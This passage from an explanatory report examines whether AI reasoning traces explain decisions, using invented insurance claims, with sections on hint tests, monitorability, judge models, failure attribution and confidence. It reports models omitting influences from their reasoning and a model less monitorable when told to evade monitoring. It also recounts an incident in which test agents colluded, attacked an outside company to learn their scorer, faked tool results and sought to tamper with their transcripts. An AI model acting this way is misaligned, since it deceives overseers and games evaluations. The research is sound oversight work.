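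These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are counted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, which Young suggests may be due to more explicit hints, a changed model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even on identical transcripts, the overall rate was 69.7% with a single model as judge and 82.6% with keyword rules backed by three other judges. For the professor hints, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. The keyword rules count any mention of the professor, while the single judge assesses whether the reasoning relied on him.

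Young's comparison of models' reasoning with their final replies is the most worrying one for anyone who stores only a rationale field. Keyword matching found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but about 28.6% of replies. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, which seems a bit strong, since a short reply to a quiz question leaves out most things. But a rationale field is part of the reply, so a workflow that keeps the field and drops the reasoning may be keeping the less informative text.

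### Two objections to the count

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Young's procedure includes only one run without the hint, so ordinary variation between runs can look like the hint's influence.

The claims history in the kitchen claim can serve as a natural hint. In the invented reruns, the model refused 90 times in 100 with the history and 40 times in 100 without it. Suppose the reasoning mentions the history in 18 of the 90 refusals. That is an acknowledgement rate of 20%, but the 90 include refusals that would have happened without the history, where the reasoning had no need to mention it. At least 50 of the 90 did depend on the history. Even if all 18 mentions are among those 50, the rate is at most 36%, and at least 32 refusals depended on the history without the reasoning mentioning it. Nobody can tell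 from these figures whether the customer's own refusal is one of them.

The other objection is that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that fail the hint test and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer then changes, the reasoning contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it would not help the kitchen customer much. The sentences about staining might well have contributed to the refusal, but a letter that repeated them and omitted the history would still mislead her.

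### Tool results and agent decisions

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, while a workflow often gets its facts from lookups. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location matters. They asked 15 open models for a view on contested questions, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied a cue about the user's leanings, with the same wording, either in the user's message or as a tool result. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the cue.

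On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap was only 8 percentage points on one model but 77 on another. Raw material such as emails also produced fewer admissions than a plain summary of the person's views. Because a model can only hide an influence that it follows, Gema and colleagues also report how often an answer follows the cue silently:

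silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

Silent following was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. The narrowing was hardly an improvement on four of those seven, because it came mainly from a rise in silent following for user messages.

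The experiment is a limited guide to workflows because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from there, and because the questions were about opinions rather than claims decisions. Still, the history lookup in the claims workflow returns the kind of material that the model was least likely to cite in its reasoning. An engineer who sees no mention of the history in the outcome call's reasoning should not conclude that it had no effect.

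*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on the decisions they write down. The models played poker and stated a decision before each move. When they had to put the decision on a marked line, the move contradicted it in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. When software guessed the decision from free text, the apparent rate was 22% to 26%, because the models mention several possible moves before settling on one. A workflow that requires the model to mark its chosen branch will avoid most of these false contradictions.

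Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes stated a decision that contradicted its own reasoning. In one set of poker hands, it had to write down its estimated share of the pot, the share it needed to break even, the rule for comparing them and its decision. In about a third of its interpretable errors, the estimate was sensible and the rule was correct, but the decision broke the rule. In one hand, it estimated 42%, needed 16.7% and restated a rule that required a raise, but then only called, citing "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

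An insurer could look for the same pattern. If the outcome call's output includes a statement that the documents disagree and the instruction to refer such claims, but the final decision is to refuse the claim, the trace shows the contradiction without a rerun. A large batch of such contradictions that all lean towards refusal would deserve attention even if each one looked borderline.

### When a task needs written reasoning

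The opposing case rests on the architecture of language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through a token the model has written. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long chain of consecutive steps must pass through the text, which people can by default understand. They distinguish this necessity from a model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't have to, which is less dependable. They also concede that even on a hard task, the text may leave out other reasoning that matters.

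Mouseli and Moayedi provide strong evidence that a model can use its written reasoning to compute its choice. Their agent had to move files without touching locked ones. It was told when a lock changed but not the lock's new state, so it had to work out each lock's state from the history. A small Qwen model tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning, and in 1.4% to 2.3% with it. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length did not bring the same benefit. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the agent's own history.

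So reasoning can drive an action and still omit an influence. Which of these matters more depends on what the reasoning is used for. A safety team can gain a lot from reasoning that reveals a dangerous plan most of the time, but the kitchen customer needs the cause of one refusal. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether reasoning text is informative enough for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might be. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, prefers to treat the text as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than a narrative. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that such text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

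Her claim is also simple enough that a model can probably compare the one plumber's note with the one clause without writing anything down, so the argument from necessity gives little assurance here. The argument would be stronger for a claim with eleven invoices, a deductible and depreciation to work out. As a rough test, an engineer can run stored claims with reasoning switched off. If the branches hardly change, the model did not need the written steps to reach them.

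Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) repeats a 2025 finding that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement. In tests by Gema and colleagues, a higher effort setting reduced silent following on both GPT-OSS models but had no clear effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Monitorability can change with the model

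Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-compute scores for two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The stated reasoning for the kitchen refusal would probably score well on both despite omitting the claims history, because staining plus an exclusion for gradual leaks is easy to follow and enough to reach "refuse".

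Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could decline if developers train the reasoning to look good, scale up training that rewards only results, or adopt architectures that compute more between written tokens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company also found Astra better aligned overall. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

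Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

None of this was about insurance claims, and a claims model has no instructions to hide anything. But an insurer that switches models cannot assume that the new model's reasons are as informative as the old one's, even if they read better. It would have to repeat its own hint tests after each switch.

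### Using a logged reason

A model's stated reasons are an easy source of hypotheses to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose edits to an input that would change their own decisions, and larger models' edits worked more often. The insurer could ask the model what change to the kitchen claim would have led to payment, make that change and rerun the call. Even if the decision stays the same, the rerun has tested a specific hypothesis. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also supports this use, because it found that explanations helped both people and judge models predict what a model would do on altered inputs.

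A model's stated reason cannot replace rerunning the decision with altered input and checking the output. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two methods on decisions about whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations used the fewest tokens but were clearly less effective than those computed from reruns.

A stated reason also contains claims that someone can check against the rest of the trace. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces necessary but insufficient, and recommend linking each stated intention to the action and tool result that followed, so that any gap between what the agent wrote and what it did is visible. The table makes these links for the invented refusal.

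| Claim in or behind the stated reason | How to check it | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber's note mentions old staining | Read the note in the assembled context | Correct |
| Clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks | Read the wording the lookup returned | Correct |
| The staining points to a long-standing leak | Ask a claims handler | Disputed, since the note blames a failed hose joint |
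| The staining led the model to refuse | Remove the remark and rerun | Not yet tested |
| Nothing else mattered | Remove other items and rerun | False, since the claims history had a large influence |

The first two checks take a minute and catch invented facts. The third concerns support. The last two test whether the stated reasons influenced the choice, so only they need reruns. Resampling the run from the sentence about staining might show that the stated motive had little effect.

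Until someone has run those tests, the insurer can truthfully tell the customer that the model's output cited the staining and clause 4.2, but it should not tell her that the workflow refused her claim because of the staining.

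## Can another model read the trace and explain it?

A person can check the stated reason for the kitchen refusal against the decision record in a few minutes, but nobody can do that for every refusal in a year. Free-running agents can also produce traces far longer than the record of an insurance claim. Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems, says a single agent transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person would need about 15 hours to read 300,000 tokens once, assuming 250 words a minute and three words to every four tokens. Researchers and companies therefore often give the traces to another language model.

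Much like an outside auditor, a model reading the trace can report what happened and compare the choice with the documents, but it can only guess what influenced the choice until someone reruns the step.

### Rubrics and judge models

The usual method is to have a judge model (a language model that grades text) apply a rubric (a written set of criteria) to each trace separately. Transluce's tool Docent works this way. The judge returns a label from a fixed list, such as pass or fail, with an explanation. Transluce lets users require the explanation to cite passages in the transcript. In one example from Transluce, the judge checks whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, records which files and why. A second step groups the answers by root cause.

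The hypothetical insurer could use this rubric on its refusals: "Does the reasoning treat the customer's earlier claims as a ground for refusal? Answer yes, no or unclear, and quote the sentence." A few lines of code can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted sentence is in the trace, but this check won't show whether the judge misread the sentence or overlooked another passage.

Writing a precise rubric is hard. Transluce notes that people can easily recognise behaviour such as cheating but struggle to describe it precisely, and that judge models interpret rubrics literally. Suppose the outcome call's output mentions "third claim in three years" and then moves on to the staining. One reader would call that a ground for refusal and another a passing remark, and both readings fit the rubric above. Transluce used to recommend a separate agent for refining rubrics, but now prefers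 a plan of reading steps that the user reviews and edits directly.

RAND, a research organisation, warns that existing judge methods are biased, not very robust and agree poorly with experts, particularly in specialised fields. Insurance law is arguably one such field, so the insurer should compare the judge's assessments with those of its own claims handlers before relying on it.

Suppose two handlers read 200 refusals and find that 40 meet the rubric. The judge flags 50, and 32 of those are among the 40. Its recall, the share of real cases that it found, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 64%. The judge and the handlers give the same label in 174 of the 200 cases, or 87%, which sounds good, except that a judge answering "no" every time would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

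κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share one would expect if both sides gave out their labels at random, each at its own rate. Here pₑ = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, so κ = 0.22 / 0.35, or about 0.63. The judge that always answers "no" gets zero.

### A report with pointers into the trace

A rubric covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to ask about. Vineis and colleagues instead built a system that goes through the entire trace and explains it to the agent's user. It first writes a structured report, then turns the report into prose:

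1. The system converts the trace to a standard sequence of steps. It keeps tool inputs, which the agent wrote, apart from tool outputs.
2. It splits the user's goal into requirements that one can check separately.
3. At each step, a model proposes three marks for each requirement. Behavioural commitment means that the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own reflections and tool inputs, and external evidence from its environment, such as tool outputs. Every positive mark needs a pointer to a particular item in the trace.
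4. Code discards marks whose pointers lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of item. An optional check also tests whether the cited content entails the requirement.
5. Code combines the three marks into one of eight labels.
6. A model writes the explanation and may refer only to items in the report.

The table applies the labels to one requirement of the kitchen claim, "establish that the damage built up over time". It assumes that the insurer counts attachments as external evidence.

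| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Kitchen claim (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The model refuses; its reasoning and a document both establish gradual damage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | It refuses; only its own reasoning establishes this |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | It refuses; only a document establishes this |
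| No | No | No | Genuine gap | It refers the claim as unclear, and nothing in the trace settles the point |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | It refuses, and nothing in the trace establishes gradual damage |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Its reasoning settles the point, but it refers the claim as unclear |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | A document settles the point, but it refers the claim as unclear |
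| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Both settle the point, but it refers the claim as unclear |

Vineis and colleagues class the first four rows as matches between behaviour and evidence and the last four as mismatches. The actual refusal belongs in the first or second row, depending on whether a remark about old staining is enough to establish gradual damage. The pointer shows only that the remark exists, so the system has to make the same disputed judgement as a claims handler. The second row, where a refusal rests only on the model's own assertion, counts as a match, but an insurer would presumably want a person to review such a refusal.

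A larger gap is that the labels cover only requirements drawn from the goal. Deciding a claim correctly doesn't involve counting earlier claims against the customer, so no requirement would mention the claims history. The report could label the refusal fully grounded even though removing the history would have made a refusal much less likely.

### How well the reports did

Vineis and colleagues tested the system on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. Three agents each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two of them also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts. The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote all the reports and explanations, so differences in quality come from the procedure. The full system produced an explanation for every trace. Asking the model directly to explain the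 trace failed on 99 of them after 20 attempts, at least partly because some traces were too long for the model.

For 32 traces, a human annotator filled in the same structure by hand. The fidelity score compares a generated report with this reference:

fidelity = requirements represented correctly / requirements in the human reference,

with both counts summed over all steps. The system's reports averaged 0.816. When the same model received the trace and had to fill in the whole structure from a single prompt, its reports averaged 0.061.

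That gap is very large, but the score is the researchers' own and very strict. A single wrong mark or wrongly assigned piece of evidence makes a requirement count as an error at that step, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the report was false. The system also did worse on the only traces from somebody else's agent, scoring 0.644 against 0.904 for its best agent, possibly because those outside traces mostly recorded reasoning without explicit tool calls.

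The ratings of the finished explanations are easier to interpret. Human raters judged 46% of the directly prompted narratives unfaithful to the trace, and none of those from the full system. They still rated 73% of the directly prompted narratives positively for completeness. A customer or manager who saw only the narrative would have had little reason to doubt it.

The experiment also compared a judge model with the human raters. On the direct narratives that both rated, people were satisfied overall with 22% and the judge with 83%. Across all versions, the judge caught only 11 of the 33 narratives that people had rated poorly overall. It did much better on faithfulness when it could compare a narrative with the system's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful. The published percentages imply that it also flagged about 20 narratives that people had accepted,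 so more than half its flags were false alarms. The check could still be worthwhile for an insurer whose handlers review every flag.

The 32 human-checked traces came from only 12 questions, and answering a question is a tidier task than deciding a claim. The system also cannot explain what the trace leaves out. Watson, a 2024 system, tried to fill one such gap by reconstructing reasoning that a model had not written down. But many lines of reasoning can end in "refuse", and a reconstruction yields one plausible candidate. An engineer can use it to decide what to test. It belongs among the inferred links in the provenance graph, not in the field for the model's own reasoning.

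### Which step went wrong?

When a run fails, engineers often want the number of the step that caused the failure more than a narrative. Research on failure attribution aims to find that step automatically. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. If an ombudsman overturned the kitchen refusal, that step would probably be the type call, whose label brought in the exclusion clause, even though the outcome call would seem the obvious cause.

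For N failed runs, with t̂ᵢ the step that a method names in run i and tᵢ* the correct one, the main measure is

step accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[t̂ᵢ = tᵢ*],

where 1[…] is one if the two match and zero otherwise. Agent accuracy is coarser and asks only whether the method named the right agent. In the claims workflow, the documents call can run twice. A method that blames its first run when the error was in the second gets the agent right and the step wrong.

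*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports step accuracy with a tolerance, which accepts any answer within δ steps of the correct one. A tolerance makes sense for an agent that takes a hundred steps, but the kitchen run has only seven operations, from the type call to the routing code. Allowing three steps either side of the clause lookup would accept any of them as the answer.

Work on this question builds on two benchmarks from 2025. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When has 184 failed traces from multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-4o, so their mistakes may differ from those of current models. Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL pairs human-annotated traces with a classification of agent failures. Vineis and colleagues, who took their external traces from TRAIL, cite it as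 evidence that the leading models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing such failures.

Methods have improved since, but finding the exact step is still difficult. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When for EMFA, a method that models how errors spread between agents. Step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method compared. EMFA also identified the agent less accurately on some longer traces, perhaps because it looks for particular patterns of spreading error and misses failures that don't fit them.

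*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) computes an error score for each step without generating any text. In Zhu's tests, it was better at finding the faulty step than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. It might suit an engineer with thousands of failed runs to sort, since it shows where to look in each run, but it doesn't explain what went wrong.

Testing whether a model can find the faulty step also requires knowing which step was at fault. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed traces. Its builders started from successful runs, injected an error at a known step and kept only the runs that then failed. This is better evidence than an annotator's opinion after the fact, but injected errors may look different from natural ones. As in the hint test, some runs could also have failed by chance rather than because of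 the change, unless the builders repeated them to check.

Some failures may have no single step responsible for them. A claims handler might blame the documents call in the kitchen run, since a second document could have corrected the wrong label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several failure-inducing steps and asks the model to give a reason and a better action for each. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored these answers, and two other judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. So the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but if all three judges are lenient in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence of how people would judge the answers.

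### Reading 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish, among other things, why they did it.

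Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take a person more than 30 working years to read.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The researchers ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model went through each transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers checked what they could by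 hand. They used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

They also tested whether they had the right transcripts. An analysis agent took 100 random messages and searched for the action that had sent each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely sender for six more. The check mattered because an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had contained only around 30% of the relevant activity.

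Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged every motive expressed in them. They tagged 97 transcripts for an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade the agents' tasks, and 89 for an interest in solutions or records of other runs, but only 21 for helping other agents. When an analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each transcript, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

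It is hard to see how anyone could have reached that conclusion without the reasoning text. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they got their answers, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. From the actions alone, an attempt to get around the expected check could easily have looked like ordinary stealing of answers.

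The evidence for the motive is still fairly weak. METR had no time to inspect the tags carefully and often found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The tags record what the agents wrote, which may leave out other influences, just as the claims model's reasoning can. METR also could not rerun the agents with something changed, because it had no access to the research model behind about 95% of them.

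The results of the sweeps also depended on wording. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50%. Another sweep, for agents that considered alerting a human, returned ten hits, of which METR counted between three and six as real.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but an early sweep for deception had missed them, and the later sweep that found the 96 transcripts missed others. The transcripts recorded the faked results as genuine, so a hash chain would have protected them from later changes, as it would any other entry.

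METR had three worries about its reading agents. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no lying by the reading agents but couldn't rule it out, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5% of the agents in the incident.

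OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also limited verbatim reasoning excerpts to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. As a result, outside readers can check only a small part of the evidence.

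## How confident was the model when it chose?

The record of a refusal can read the same whether the model would refuse in 99 runs out of 100 or in only 55. Confidence measures are meant to show that difference. Some estimate how often the model would make the same choice and others estimate how likely the choice is to be right, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Measure | How to get it | Extra cost | Access needed |
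|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Read the probability of the branch name as the model writes it | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | A few tokens, or one more call | Text only |
| Agreement | Rerun the call k times and count how often the branch recurs | k calls | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Rerun the call, group the answers by meaning, and measure the spread over the groups | k calls and many comparisons | Text, and a model that compares meanings |

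### A label without reasoning

In another invented claim, a customer wants 900 euros for a bicycle stolen from a shared cellar. His form gives the date of the theft as 3 May, but the police report gives it as 4 May. The outcome prompt includes an instruction to refer claims whose documents conflict, so the model has to decide whether a one-day difference counts as a conflict.

Suppose an engineer first makes the outcome call answer at once, with a single word. The model gives "pay" a probability of 0.62, "refuse" 0.08, "refer" 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.10. Dividing by 0.90 rescales the three branches to 0.69, 0.09 and 0.22. Their entropy is

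H(B) = −Σ_b P(b) log₂ P(b) = 1.16 bits.

The entropy would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if the three branches were equally likely, and zero if the choice were certain. Paying is the model's most likely choice, but it is far from certain.

The 0.10 that rescaling leaves out still affects the workflow, because the insurer's routing code refers every claim for which it finds no known branch. The workflow would therefore refer this claim in 30% of runs rather than 22%. The rescaled figures describe the model's preference among the labels, so the raw ones are needed to predict what happens to the customer.

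Branch names can also cause trouble. If a model's vocabulary splits both "refuse" and "refer" so that the first piece is "ref", the probability of that piece covers two branches, and the engineer has to multiply the probabilities of all the pieces in each name. It is easier to give the branches names that start differently, such as A, B and C.

### When the model reasons first

The invented outcome call normally writes its reasoning before the branch, so the label probabilities are conditional on that reasoning. Suppose it writes ten reasoning texts about the bicycle. In seven, it dismisses the date as a slip, then gives "pay" a probability of 0.99 and "refer" 0.01. In the other three, it treats the date as a disagreement, and the two probabilities swap.

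The log of a single run shows a branch chosen with 99% probability whichever text the model happened to write. The entropy within each text is only 0.081 bits. Averaged over the ten texts, though, "pay" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696 and "refer" 0.304, which gives 0.886 bits. With R for the reasoning text, the two figures fit together as

H(B) = H(B | R) + I(B; R)
0.886 = 0.081 + 0.805.

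H(B | R) is the average uncertainty about the branch that remains once the text is written. The mutual information, I(B; R), is the uncertainty that comes from differences between texts. Here it makes up 91% of the total, and the label probability from a single run can't show it. It is also the useful part for the engineer, because it points to how the model reads the two dates rather than to its final word.

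The gap between the recorded probability and the rerun results is smaller for the kitchen claim. The recorded probability of "refuse" is 0.97, and 90 of the 100 reruns ended in refusal.

Experiments on vision-language models, which read images as well as text, support this. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability of the final answer rose over the course of the reasoning text at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The paper's explanation is that the text converges on a conclusion and often mentions it several times, so the model gives those words a high probability when it answers. Longer texts went with lower confidence, so length alone does not explain the rise.

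*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an entropy formula of the same form, but with the model's parameters in place of the reasoning text. Its second term measures how much predictions would differ between models that fit the training data, and researchers usually interpret it as missing knowledge. The 0.805 bits in the bicycle claim do not have that meaning, because they come from one model with one set of parameters. The fault may well be in the prompt, which doesn't specify whether one day counts.

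One could also look for doubt in the reasoning text itself. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) defines token confidence at position i from the k most likely tokens there:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j).

The value is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative. The average over a whole text distinguished correct from incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems, but a few very confident tokens can mask stretches of low confidence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) therefore tracked how uncertainty changed over the text, and found that this strongly predicted whether answers to mathematics and logic problems were correct.

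Text length may explain part of this. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that much of what confidence filtering detected in the texts it studied was their length. An insurer should check whether filtering by word count works as well.

### Which interfaces still return token probabilities?

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, which rules out label probability as a general method.

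Support for token probabilities can change between versions of OpenAI's models. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. A user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them when the reasoning effort is set to "none". But the same user got an empty list of probabilities when forcing the output into a fixed JSON structure, which many workflows do to get a clean branch name.

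OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives "none" as the default reasoning effort. OpenAI still offers that setting for GPT-5.6 but doesn't support it for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule in the error message still applies, GPT-6.1 Sol returns no token probabilities, and an engineer using the earlier models has to choose between token probabilities and reasoning.

Open-weight models are more likely to expose token probabilities. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) obtained the five most likely tokens at each position from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 through the hosting company Together AI. Its agents wrote actions as ordinary text instead of using the models' built-in tool calling, so that the probabilities of the action were visible for every model. An insurer can check whether its own model returns these probabilities with one test call, preferably before it designs a monitoring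 system that depends on them.

### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model. Bouchard and Chauhan asked the agent whether its run had succeeded, yes or no, and how likely that answer was to be right. A "no" with 80% confidence counts as 20% confidence in success. They also tested a variant that asks for "True" or "False" and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score, which again requires token probabilities.

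"How sure are you?" could mean how likely the branch is to be right or how likely the model is to choose it again. The insurer might instead ask how likely an experienced claims handler would be to confirm the outcome. Asking in a separate call after the choice is safer, because adding a confidence field to the original call can change the choice.

The drawback is that the number need not reflect the process that produced the branch. Oh and colleagues note that the method lacks the theoretical basis of the other approaches, and that an agent's growing context can inflate its stated confidence. Lin and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but also evidence that training on human feedback can make their self-reports less reliable and more overconfident.

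### Agreement and semantic entropy

Measuring agreement across reruns doesn't require token probabilities or the model's self-reported confidence. It also captures variation in the reasoning, because the model writes a new reasoning text each time. However, it requires extra runs, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If seven of ten reruns pay the bicycle claim, a 95% interval for the long-run share that would pay it runs from about 40% to 89%.

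High agreement does not make a choice right. If the model misreads clause 4.2 the same way every time, it will refuse the same valid claim 100 times out of 100. The insurer could also raise agreement at every decision point by lowering the temperature, without improving any decision.

When answers are free text, counting identical ones overstates the spread. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning before it measures the spread:

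SE = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c, or their share of the probability if the model returns it. A second model usually forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other.

The outcome call does not need this grouping, because "pay", "refuse" and "refer" are already the groups. The documents call might need it. If it writes ten different messages to the bicycle's owner, six asking for photographs of the cellar door and four asking for proof of purchase, the entropy is 3.32 bits across the ten messages but only 0.97 bits across the two groups.

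Grouping ten messages can take 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if the second model checks both directions. The grouping can also miss differences that matter to a workflow. Lin and colleagues point out that two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. A request for photographs and a request for photographs within seven days may well be grouped together, though only the second starts a deadline.

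Taking k samples at each of T steps requires about k × T model calls, so longer runs need more. Sampling each of the claims workflow's three model calls ten times takes 30 calls per claim, or more if the documents call runs twice. Rerunning the whole workflow can also have side effects, such as sending the bicycle's owner ten letters, so the reruns have to use stored lookups and a dummy mail system.

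### Calibration

A confidence score c is calibrated if, among all choices with c = p, a share p turn out right:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p,

where Y is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Checking this requires someone to establish which choices were right. The insurer can't use complaints alone, because customers rarely complain about being paid too much. It would have to give its claims handlers a random sample to decide afresh.

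Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the choices into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |share rightₘ − mean confidenceₘ|,

with nₘ of the N choices in bin m. The table applies it to an invented review of 1,000 outcome calls.

| Stated confidence | Choices | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 |

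The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06. It depends on the number of bins, and small bins tend to raise it.

An ECE of zero is easy to get and doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. In the invented review, 810 of the 1,000 choices were right, so a program that reports 0.81 for every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the insurer decide which claims to check. Evaluations therefore usually also report AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right choice has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when confidence is random or constant. The Brier score is the mean of (c − Y)², and lower is better. The stated confidences above are less well calibrated than the constant but more useful, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.146 against 0.154.

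### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated run

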